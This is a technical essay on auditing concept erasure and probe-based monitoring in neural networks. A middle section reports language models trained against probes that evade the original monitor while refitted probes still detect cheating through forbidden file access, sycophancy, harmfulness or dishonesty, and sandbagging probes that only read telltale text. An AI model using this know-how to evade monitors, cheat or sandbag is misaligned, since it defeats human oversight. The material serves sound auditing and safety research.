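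The linear encoding returns immediately after each removal, for the reasons given above. A non-linear code grows more slowly at first, because strengthening it does not help until the block above can decode it, and learning to decode it does not help while it is weak. Each removal resets the linear encoding to zero without affecting the non-linear code, so frequent removals give the non-linear code time to become the better way to encode the variable.

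These results come from a single run, and the boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not stable. Fel and colleagues trained five more networks from different random starting points, with 20 steps between removals. For the first 500 steps, the variable kept returning in linear form. Then a non-linear code took over in all five networks. Within 800 steps, accuracy just after a removal was within 0.01 of the best possible. An MLP probe read the variable with an R² of 0.95 to 0.96, while the linear probe's R² had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.27 just before each removal. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the developer's removal schedule which kind of encoding to expect.

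She also cannot easily repeat the accuracy test on a real screener. Fel and colleagues knew the best accuracy possible without the variable because they had generated the data. Nobody knows how well a screener could predict recruiters' ratings without gender, and a drop in accuracy after a new removal may come partly from losing information about experience.

### How an ordinary neuron produces the code

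The non-linear code in these networks is approximately a product, like the second number in the earlier four-applicant example. A single ReLU neuron can produce such a product. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b), where a is a seniority signal (2 for senior applicants, −2 for junior applicants) and b is a gender signal (1 for women, −1 for men).

| Applicant | a | b | Neuron's output | Output after removing gender's average effect |
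|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior woman | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Junior woman | −2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Senior man | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Junior man | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The neuron outputs zero for all junior applicants, so gender changes its output only for senior ones. The average output is 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men. Subtracting 0.5 from each woman's output and adding 0.5 to each man's makes both averages 1, so a linear probe no longer detects a difference. But the senior woman's output is now 1 above the senior man's, and the junior woman's is 1 below the junior man's. A later neuron that also receives seniority can compute the applicant's gender.

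Fel and colleagues derive this for all values of a and b:

ReLU(a + b) = ½(a + max(|a|, |b|)) + ½(b + m), where m = ab / max(|a|, |b|)

The first bracket stays the same when b changes sign, so it doesn't indicate whether the applicant is a woman or a man. The second bracket contains b and m. Linear removal cancels b but leaves m, which has the same sign as the product ab. Across a layer, these terms combine into roughly the variable times a weighted sum of the core features, divided by the size of the input. In the five trained networks, this formula explained 92% to 94% of the variation in the code.

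The derivation does not depend on training. Fel and colleagues found that in untrained networks with random weights, an MLP probe read the variable with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 after a removal that left linear probes unable to read it. In the trained networks, the MLP probe's R² was 0.90 to 0.93 just after the first removal. An auditor should therefore expect a non-linear probe to succeed after a purely linear removal, and its success is not a sign that training has hidden the variable.

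Training under repeated removal made the code stronger and changed how the later block used it. The code grew from 8–9% of the activation's typical size to 27–29%. For the first few hundred steps, accuracy just after a removal stayed near 0.61, the best possible without the variable on this version of the task. By the end of training it was 0.79, almost the best possible with the variable. An MLP probe could read the variable at both stages, but the network relied on it only at the later one.

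### The same linear zero without use

Fel and colleagues also ran the experiment without the block above the removal point, so that the network's output was a weighted sum of the activations. When they removed the variable's linear trace every 10 steps, an MLP probe could still recover the variable with an R² of 0.93, but the network's accuracy at predicting the label fell to 0.50. The variable was still encoded, but this network could not use it for the prediction.

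They prove that such a code cannot reduce the error of a weighted sum. Just after an exact removal, the remaining error is proportional to the variable, which has zero covariance with the code, so adding any multiple of the code to the output does not bring the output closer to the right answer. In the example, if the output layer scores senior women too low, using the code to raise their scores would lower the scores of junior women by the same amount.

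The proof concerns only whether the code can reduce the error. A linear output could still depend on the variable, since the earlier interview rule selected half of the women and no men from a layer with equal averages. In five further runs with a linear output, however, the network's output became nearly constant, so it could depend only slightly on the variable or on anything else.

An accuracy of 0.50 is also well below the 0.652 possible without the variable. The repeated removals had taken out the core features too, so the control does not show a network that works normally without using a variable it encodes.

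Just after a removal, a linear probe gives the same result in both networks. The network with a non-linear block above that point predicted the label almost as well as the variable allowed, while the one with only a linear output could not use the variable to predict the label at all. A probe at the removal point does not detect this difference because it lies in the later layers.

### The same pattern in an image network

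The bird experiment shows a similar effect in a larger network already trained on real images. LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2 nearly hid the background from linear probes at that layer, but a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Fel and colleagues let all of the network's weights change during this training, which used 2,066 images.

The activations for land and water backgrounds still spread out in different directions around their shared average. A non-linear probe restricted to the two directions of greatest variation detected the background with an AUROC of 0.842. The product code produces this kind of difference in spread, although Fel and colleagues do not claim that DINOv2 uses the exact formula from the small networks.

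A non-linear probe fitted before this training also scored above 0.98 afterwards. This suggests that the non-linear information was there from the start and that training left most of it unchanged, as expected from the results on untrained networks. The probe scores alone don't show how much the bird classification depended on that information.

At the last layer, however, both the fixed probe and the refitted non-linear probe failed after Fel and colleagues applied the same kinds of linear removal. They interpret this as erasure and suggest that a code forms only where a later non-linear layer can decode it, whereas the last layer feeds a linear output. But they also describe the fully trainable network as having a three-layer non-linear output stage, so this explanation may not fit these runs. The difference between layers still shows that an auditor can't assume a result at one layer holds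 at another, even with the same network and removal method.

### What favours each outcome

The three outcomes produce different combinations of probe results.

| Outcome | Fixed probe | Refitted linear probe | Non-linear probe | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | Weakens or fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The variable helps with the task, and the developer rarely or never updates the removed direction. |
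| Non-linear code | Fails | Fails or nearly fails | Succeeds | The variable helps with the task, the developer updates the removal often, and later layers can decode the code. |
| Erasure | Fails | Fails | Fails | A penalty pushes the encoder to stop computing the variable. |

How often the penalised direction must be updated depends on the learning rate and on how much task performance drops without the variable. In one set of DINOv2 runs, Fel and colleagues penalised the output's reliance on the background along a direction that they updated periodically. Updating it every 50 steps kept the background's influence low, but when they updated it every 5,000 steps, the influence grew back between updates.

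Refitting the probe frequently does not always produce a non-linear code. In the same researchers' language-model experiments, which included training against a probe refitted after every update, non-linear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, and the gap was about as large without the penalty. The small-network results show that a non-linear code can develop under this kind of training, but not how often it does in large models.

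The gradient argument does not imply erasure, because a projection does not push the encoder to stop computing the variable, but some penalties do. Fel and colleagues used a penalty that multiplies the output's sensitivity to the background direction by the activation's position along that direction. Training can shrink this product by making the output insensitive to the background or by making the encoder stop representing it along that direction. When they gradually increased the gradient through the activation's position, the network switched abruptly from keeping the background readable to losing it. Stronger penalties made the switch happen sooner. When they blocked that gradient, the background stayed readable.

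The evidence that this penalty completely erased the background is mixed. In one comparison, the refitted non-linear probe failed along with the fixed one. But in a more detailed record of training with the same penalty, the scores of refitted linear and non-linear probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84, still far above chance. In ResNet-50, an older image network, the background remained linearly readable throughout. These results fit a reduction in what the layer encodes about the background better than complete removal.

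Even if every probe an auditor tries fails, another kind might succeed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a case in which an MLP probe recovered an erased variable with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% expected from guessing, while a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% on the same activations. The difference is small, but an auditor who used only the MLP probe could have wrongly concluded that no information about the variable remained.

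Fel and colleagues do not claim that their list of outcomes is complete. A network might spread a variable across several layers or token positions, or combine it with more than one other feature. Suppose a layer holds c, d and the product gcd, where c is seniority, d is whether the applicant has a degree, and g is gender, all independent, equally balanced and coded as +1 or −1. Women and men have the same averages, variances and covariance between every pair of numbers. A probe that tests pairs of numbers for gender differences would detect the product code but not this one, even though multiplying all three numbers recovers gender exactly.

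## How to check that the linear reading is really gone

Claim (b) is that no linear probe can predict gender from a layer, but an auditor can try only some of them. She can support the claim by showing that new probes fitted to the trained model fail on unseen inputs, including at other layers and token positions and among applicants with the same rating. She should also report how large a signal her sample could have missed.

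### A new probe on the trained model

An early experiment shows why a score from training can't replace a new probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to predict from a tweet's words whether its author had used a positive or a negative emoji. They wanted to remove information about the author's race, which the dataset's creators had estimated from location and wording. Half of the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used gradient reversal to train the network against an adversary, whose accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

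They then stopped training the network and fitted a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to its activations. The new classifier scored 56.0% on the same 10,000 development tweets, a sample large enough that chance would rarely shift the score by more than one point. It scored 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the network was trained without an adversary, the score on the development tweets was 64.5%. Adversarial training had therefore removed some information about race, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. In another dataset, a new classifier for gender scored 58.5% after adversarial training and 60.1% without it.

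A likely reason is that the adversary had to learn from a network that changed at every step, while the new classifier learned from a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden neurons, gave the adversary more weight, and used several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy on race fell to 54.8%, but with ten, the network failed to learn its main task. None of these methods removed the information completely.

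The experiment shows that an adversary's score during training is a poor measure of what another classifier can learn afterwards. The same problem can arise with a linear adversary, but here both the adversary and the new classifier were small MLPs, so the experiment does not show that information had moved out of reach of linear probes.

Fel and colleagues found a similar gap in three language-model experiments, this time with linear probes. In the first, a model played Countdown, a number game, and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. Training penalised activations that a probe associated with opening the file. In the second, they penalised a model's reliance on a direction associated with sycophancy, here changing an answer when a user objects. In the third, they trained two models against a probe for harmful answers. The table shows the results when gradients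 could change the activations that the probe or penalty used.

| Variable | Measure | Original probe, before training | Original probe, after training | Refitted linear probe, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file access | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Sycophancy | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Harmfulness | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5. The refitted Countdown probe shows that the model still distinguished forbidden from permitted file access almost perfectly. Someone who checked only the original probe might have concluded that the model had almost stopped distinguishing them.

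The harmfulness result became more extreme with longer training. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC on one model was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, and an MLP added only 0.02 to 0.04. These harmfulness results come from a single random seed.

The original probe held up better when no gradient flowed through its score. In Countdown, its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In the harmfulness experiment, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when it only supplied a reward. But Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that representations can drift away from a fixed detector during reinforcement learning even without a penalty.

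Checking that the linear reading is gone requires scoring the probes, not just comparing the old and new probe directions, because a direction can rotate a long way and still leave the two classes on different sides of the old boundary. In one harmfulness run, the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84.

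### A shifted threshold

The harmfulness experiment used a method from Libon and colleagues' *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They trained two language models against harmfulness probes and a third against dishonesty probes, and compared frozen probes with probes they updated after every training step. With frozen harmfulness probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Updating the probes reduced both harmful compliance and dishonesty.

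They then fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. For harmfulness, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Harmfulness also remained readable when the training probe was frozen and when the developers trained against a set of non-linear probes.

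The frozen probe failed partly because all the activations had shifted. Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average, safe ones score −2, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 5, the averages become −3 and −7, and the probe may flag nothing. Its AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed, and adding 5 to the probe's constant would restore its original flags. An auditor who reports only how many answers the old probe flags could therefore mistake a change in the average score for a loss of information.

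In their harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues found a fall in AUROC, which depends on the order of the scores. That order must have changed, so a uniform shift can't explain the whole fall. For Countdown, they reported balanced accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, so a shift may explain part of that fall.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* also reports that models evade frozen probes by shifting activations across a fixed boundary, while a new linear probe still separates harmful from benign activations at every layer. Its models and methods closely resemble those of Libon and colleagues, so the two results may not be independent. Wehner and Fritz (2025) studied a different task in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, where they penalised a small language model using toxicity probes. Afterwards, the probes used in training had AUROCs of 0.942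 to 0.958, and refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.973.

These studies suggest that when a developer trains a language model against a probe and reports a reading near chance, the result often holds for that probe but not for all linear probes. There are exceptions, such as the image network in which a refitted probe reached only 0.59 after LEACE, but an auditor needs to refit a probe to tell whether a given model is one of them.

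### Inputs that training has not touched

The auditor needs to test the probe on résumés that were not used to fit either the probe or the removal method. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that after LEACE, a fully fitted logistic probe must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. LEACE makes the two groups' averages equal on that data, so the score is no evidence about new résumés. On new résumés the averages will differ slightly, and a probe may detect the difference.

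Splitting the data only after the removal can instead make the probe's score misleadingly low. Suppose a developer equalises men's and women's average activations over all 2,000 résumés, and an auditor then fits a probe on 1,000 of them and tests it on the rest. If the women's average is slightly higher than the men's in the first half, it must be slightly lower in the second, provided both halves have the same mix of genders. The probe will then tend to score below chance. The auditor should set the test résumés aside before the removal, and keep different versions of one person's résumé in the same part of the split.

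Which model wrote the test texts also matters, because a model that has learned not to cheat produces few examples of cheating for a new probe to learn from. In Countdown, Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by running each trained version on texts the original model had written. Because the texts stayed the same, any change in a probe's score had to come from the activations. This test shows whether the trained model distinguishes cheating in text it is given, which may differ from what happens when it writes its own.

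Finally, the auditor should fit the same kind of probe to the original model, with the same number of examples, because a low score after training means little if the score was already low. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, Libon and colleagues' new dishonesty probes had AUROCs of only 0.72 and 0.69, but the original model's was 0.73, so the training had changed little.

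### Other layers, other tokens and the five levels

The same test has to be repeated at other layers, with a new probe trained at each one. When Fel and colleagues trained against a harmfulness probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passed through all the layers below the probe. Refitted probes still worked at those layers. Libon and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed readable at most layers, but became harder to read at some later layers when they replaced the training probe with a completely new one after every step.

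The auditor also needs to check different token positions, since gender may be readable at some and not at others. They could fit separate probes at several positions and another to the average activation over the résumé. If a probe succeeds at a token that does not itself disclose gender, the model has carried the information forward from an earlier token.

Fel and colleagues' five monitoring levels order these tests by how much of the original probe the auditor may change.

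| Level | What the auditor tries | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | This probe no longer works, which is claim (a). |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The linear signal at this layer is too weak for this test to find. This supports claim (b). |
| 3 | A new non-linear probe at the same layer | One more kind of function fails. This is partial evidence for claim (c). |
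| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The variable was not found there either. This is partial evidence for claim (e). |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The text may not disclose the variable, so the earlier failures may have nothing to do with training. |

A failure at level 5 weakens the case that training removed the variable. If a capable outside model can't infer gender from the test résumés, the screener probably couldn't either, and probes on it would have failed even before training. The auditor then needs résumés that disclose gender.

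The first three levels also provide a check on the fitting. With enough data, a higher level should score at least as well as the one below it, because it allows more probes. If it scores worse, the new probe was probably badly fitted.

In one result from Wehner and Fritz, newly fitted probes seem to have missed part of a linear signal that was still there. Wehner and Fritz trained a model, without using any probe, to prefer replies that a separate text classifier judged less toxic. Afterward, newly fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.770, while probes fitted before the training still had an AUROC of 0.866. A linear signal of about that strength must have remained, so the new probes' lower score doesn't by itself show that the model's linear encoding of toxicity had weakened. The new probes may have had too few toxic examples, because the trained model wrote toxic replies only 11% of the time,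 down from 23%. Wehner and Fritz also describe their results as noisy and used only one seed.

### A probe that had read something else

A probe's score can also fall because the probe never read the variable. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. Often the text itself revealed the behaviour, for example through a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Removing this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

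The same study also tested probes on "model organisms", which are models trained to show a particular behaviour. These models showed the behaviour without mentioning it. For sandbagging, the AUROC fell from 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation to 0.51, and for bias it fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The sandbagging probe had apparently been detecting talk about sandbagging.

Suppose a developer trains a model against such a probe until the probe does no better than chance. The model may have stopped writing the telltale sentences but may still sandbag. A new probe fitted to the same kind of text doesn't solve this, because it can learn from the same sentences. The auditor should remove those sentences from the text and check that a probe can still detect sandbagging in the original model. If it can't, its failure on the trained model isn't evidence that the linear reading is gone.

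This also limits what a successful refit proves. In an example from Libon and colleagues, a trained model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" dish, and a newly fitted harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". They take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe may just have been responding to the word. Responses to individual words could also account for some of the AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90.

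Gender on a résumé is a slightly different case, because the screener can only learn it from the text. The probe may rely on one cue while the screener uses several. If every woman's résumé in the fitting data contains "she", the probe may learn to detect the pronoun. It would then fail on résumés without pronouns, even if the screener still inferred gender from first names. The auditor should test résumés that disclose gender in different ways and report the result for each.

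### At chance overall but readable within groups

Gender can be unreadable across all applicants but readable among those with the same rating. Suppose recruiters give a high rating to 70% of women and 30% of men, and that there are equal numbers of each. After the developer removes gender's linear trace, one number in the activation has these values:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | −3 | −7 |
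| Low rating | 7 | 3 |

The average is 0 for both women (0.7 × −3 + 0.3 × 7) and men (0.3 × −7 + 0.7 × 3). By the earlier result on equal averages, no linear probe on this number can get a lower loss than a constant guess. The number's AUROC for gender is 0.51 across all applicants. But it is 1 among applicants with a high rating, and also among those with a low rating, because within each group every woman has a higher value than every man.

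He and colleagues prove that this kind of leak is unavoidable if gender and the rating are associated and the average activation still differs between high and low ratings. Under those conditions, if women and men have equal averages overall, their averages must differ within at least one rating group. This is because the overall covariance between the activation and gender is the sum of two parts. One comes from differences between women and men with the same rating, and the other comes from women having more high ratings. In the example, the first part is 0.84 and the second is −0.84. The removal makes the two parts cancel, so the first can be zero only if the second is too.

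They call such information conditional leakage. To measure it, they compute the AUROC within each group and average the results, weighting each group by its number of woman–man pairs. The auditor should also report each group's AUROC separately, because an average near 0.5 can hide a group in which the probe works well. Fitting a separate probe in each group is safer than fitting one for all, since the direction that indicates gender may differ between groups. In the earlier two-number code, for example, a woman's second number is positive if she is a senior applicant and negative if she is a junior one.

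He and colleagues used image networks' activations on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and treated the presence of a chest tube as the private variable. The two are strongly associated because doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube. After LEACE, an attacker with only the activations predicted tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But the activations still revealed something beyond the diagnosis, because tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In a further test on 85 pairs of facial attributes, this conditional leakage persisted after LEACE in all four networks.

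The association can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the example, someone who knows only an applicant's rating can predict gender with an AUROC of 0.70, because more women have high ratings. A probe with an overall AUROC of 0.70 may therefore be reading only the rating. Elazar and Goldberg dealt with this in their unbalanced experiments by training and testing the new classifier on data with equal numbers from each combination of task label and protected attribute.

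### How small a signal the test could find

Whether a probe's result counts as "no better than chance" depends on the size of the test set. If a probe detects nothing, the standard error of its AUROC is approximately √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of women and men. The table gives the range that would contain the AUROCs of 95% of such probes, and the smallest true AUROC that the auditor would have an 80% chance of distinguishing from 0.5.

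| Test résumés of each gender | Range for a useless probe | Smallest AUROC she would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.61 |
| 250 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.475–0.525 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.52 |

With 100 résumés of each gender, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.58 would often look useless. The auditor should therefore report the interval along with the score. Readers can conclude from "an AUROC of 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.485 to 0.535" that a much stronger signal is unlikely for this probe, but they can't conclude that from "at chance" alone.

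The smallest group limits the precision of tests within groups, so even a large dataset can be too small for them. The chest X-ray dataset contains 19,237 images, but only 170 show a tube without a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the AUROC is about as uncertain as it would be with 340 images with a tube and 340 without.

Testing many layers and positions can produce false positives. If the auditor tests 32 layers at ten positions each, she runs 320 tests, and about 16 would fall outside the 95% range even if gender were absent. To avoid this, she can pick the most promising layer and position on one half of her test data and measure the AUROC on the other half.

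These intervals describe uncertainty about one trained model and don't show whether another training run would give the same result. If the developer claims that the training method removes gender, not just that one screener lacks it, the auditor needs to repeat the tests on several models trained from different random seeds.

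## How to test for non-linear encoding

If every refitted linear probe fails on the screener, at every layer and token position the auditor tries, claim (b) has good support, but gender may still be encoded non-linearly. To test claim (c), that no function of a layer's activations predicts gender, she has to fit non-linear probes, whose results are harder to interpret. A probe may fail because it is the wrong kind or had too little data, and a powerful one may succeed by computing gender itself from other information in the activations.

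### Which probes to try, and in what order

Starting with the most restricted probes makes sense because they need less data and, if one succeeds, the result is more informative about how the variable is encoded.

| Probe | Codes it can detect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic: a linear probe that also receives the product of every pair of numbers in the activation, including squares | Differences in variance or covariance, such as the earlier product code (c, zc) or a distance from a centre | Few dimensions: 50 numbers give 1,275 products, but 4,096 numbers give about 8.4 million |
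| Kernel or nearest neighbour: predicts gender from the most similar training résumés | Clusters and curved boundaries of any shape, if similar activations usually share a gender | Training résumés close to each test résumé. A kernel compares every pair, so 5,000 résumés mean 25 million comparisons |
| MLP with one hidden layer | Almost any function in principle, but in practice only those that training can find | Thousands of résumés and several random starts: 256 neurons reading 4,096 numbers have about a million weights |
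| MLP with two hidden layers | Codes that take several steps to decode, such as the onion code | More data and more tuning |
| Linear probe at a later layer | Codes that the model itself decodes | No more than any other linear probe |

The auditor usually can't give a quadratic probe every product of two activations, so she first reduces the activations to the 50 or 100 directions in which they vary most. This can discard a weak encoding, so she should repeat the test with other sets of directions.

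She should also include the product of every pair of numbers she keeps, as well as their squares. In the code (c, zc), both squares are always 1, so a probe can't use them to tell women from men. If she rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the square of the first new number is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. A probe that uses only squares can therefore succeed or fail depending on the choice of axes. Adding the other products makes the result the same whichever axes she uses. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes this kind of invariance as a criterion for choosing non-linear probes.

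A linear probe at a later layer can test for non-linear encoding because the model's own layers in between supply the non-linear computation. If a linear probe can't read gender at layer 20 but can at layer 22, the model has either converted a non-linear encoding back into a linear one or copied gender from another token position. To tell which, the auditor can rerun layers 21 and 22 with attention to other positions switched off.

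A non-linear probe can also do worse than a linear one. *Activations as Features* (2025) predicted essay scores from the activations of three language models, and linear probes consistently beat MLPs with 256 hidden neurons. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) probed audio-language models for non-verbal information in speech. Across 19 layers, the MLP's accuracy minus the linear probe's ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 points and averaged −1.0. The paper concluded that the linear probes had found nearly all the information there was to find. But an MLP that scores four points below a linear probe was probably badly fitted, so it could also have missed a non-linear code. The auditor can check for this by adding a weak product code to her activations and strengthening it until her MLP detects it.

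### When the probe does the work

An MLP that predicts gender from the last token's activation may be using information about the applicant's first name, having learned from its training résumés that Maria and Anna are usually women. The screener itself may not associate those names with gender.

Whether the probe or the screener computes gender matters less for claim (c) than for stronger conclusions. If any function of the activations predicts gender, (c) is false either way. But the auditor can't infer from this that the screener has classified applicants by gender, or that training taught it to hide the classification.

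Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe finding information and a probe learning the task. They define probing as estimating I(Z;h), the information that the activation h carries about the variable Z (their mutual information). A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on this quantity, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the best.

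An awkward consequence of this definition is that activations carry exactly as much information about gender as the résumé does, provided every résumé produces a different activation. By the data-processing inequality, computation can't add information about a variable, and none is lost because a lookup table could turn each activation back into its résumé. Pimentel and colleagues consider distinct activations a mild assumption because, ignoring rounding, two texts are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same long list of real numbers.

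Taken literally, claim (c) is false of almost any layer with thousands of continuous numbers. If a developer projects out one direction of 4,096, the other 4,095 will almost certainly still distinguish every résumé. The earlier seniority example avoided this problem only because its layer held a single yes/no value. To be useful, claim (c) must refer to functions that someone could learn from a realistic number of résumés, or that the rest of the network could compute.

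Experiments in the same work show how far an estimate can be from the true information. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations must carry at least as much information about parts of speech, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages. It was not higher in the other six because probes are difficult to fit to limited data. The researchers conclude that the field should measure how easily a probe can extract a variable, but leave open how to measure this. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), limits the data available to the probe, and under this measure processing can increase information.

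### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the kind of probe instead. They choose a family of probes, V, and define the V-information from the activation h to the variable Z as

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

H_V(Z|h) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that probes in V can approach when given the activation h, and H_V(Z) is the lowest they can approach without it. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

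The product code (c, zc) shows how much the choice of V matters. With equal numbers of women and men, H_V(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose first that V is the set of logistic probes. Women and men have the same average activation, so none of these probes can beat a constant guess, and their lowest loss is also 1 bit. The linear V-information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If V also includes products, a probe can use the score a·h₁h₂ = az. It then gives the correct gender a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so its loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is 0.45 bits for a = 1, 0.07 for a = 3 and 0.01 for a = 5. The loss approaches zero as a grows, so the quadratic V-information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the full entropy of gender.

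Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. If the next layer computes z with two ReLU neurons, as in the earlier example, the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes the message usable. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, though the bound is looser for more flexible families.

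The measure doesn't determine which family of probes the auditor should use. Xu and colleagues tested methods that remove a sensitive attribute from data by training against an adversary. On three datasets, the methods worked well against the family of neural networks the adversary came from, but other families could usually extract more information about the attribute. An auditor should therefore include probes unlike the one the developer trained against. Even high quadratic V-information doesn't show that any part of the screener computes the products.

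### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted probes to meaningless labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

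| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was no better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking it to ten neurons barely reduced its accuracy and made it more selective. Dropout, a common method for preventing overfitting, didn't reliably help.

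The auditor can't copy this design directly. If she gives each résumé a random label, no probe can predict the labels of new résumés, so every probe will look selective. The control has to match the shortcut she suspects. If she thinks the MLP is memorising first names, she can give each name a random label and test on new résumés with the same names. If the MLP predicts these labels about as well as it predicts gender, it may just be using the names. She can then put different names in the training and test sets, so that memorising them no longer helps.

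*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls designed in this way. Its probes predicted whether inserting an activation from a chain of reasoning would recover the correct answer. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at each position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than the second control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so the probes were detecting more than position.

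Low selectivity doesn't show that a variable is absent. Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal way to solve Hewitt and Liang's control task is to memorise it, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise badly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. The control task requires identifying the word, and the activations encode that information, so high control accuracy partly reflects what the activations encode.

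### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference by treating probing as sending a message. Alice knows the activations and genders of a set of applicants, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice has to send Bob the genders in as few bits as possible.

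In the online version, Alice sends the genders in blocks. The first block takes 1 bit per résumé. After each block, she and the receiver fit the same probe to the genders sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. The number of bits each later block takes is the probe's total cross-entropy on it, so a probe that predicts well after few examples makes the message shorter.

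Suppose the auditor has 1,600 résumés and compares a linear code with a non-linear one. Probes for both codes reach a loss of 0.1 bits per résumé after training on 800 résumés.

| Block | Loss per résumé, linear code | Loss per résumé, non-linear code |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 100 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Next 200 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Next 400 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Last 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total message | 300 bits | 720 bits |

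The second code takes more than twice as many bits as the first, although the two would look equally readable if we compared only their final accuracy. Both messages are shorter than the 1,600 bits Alice would need without a probe.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test on ELMo. At its lowest layer, an MLP was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the online message was 302,000 bits long for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Of the ten probe designs they tried at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter message for the real ones. Message length also separated ELMo from a version with random weights above the lowest layer. At the next layer, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for the random version, while the messages were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long.

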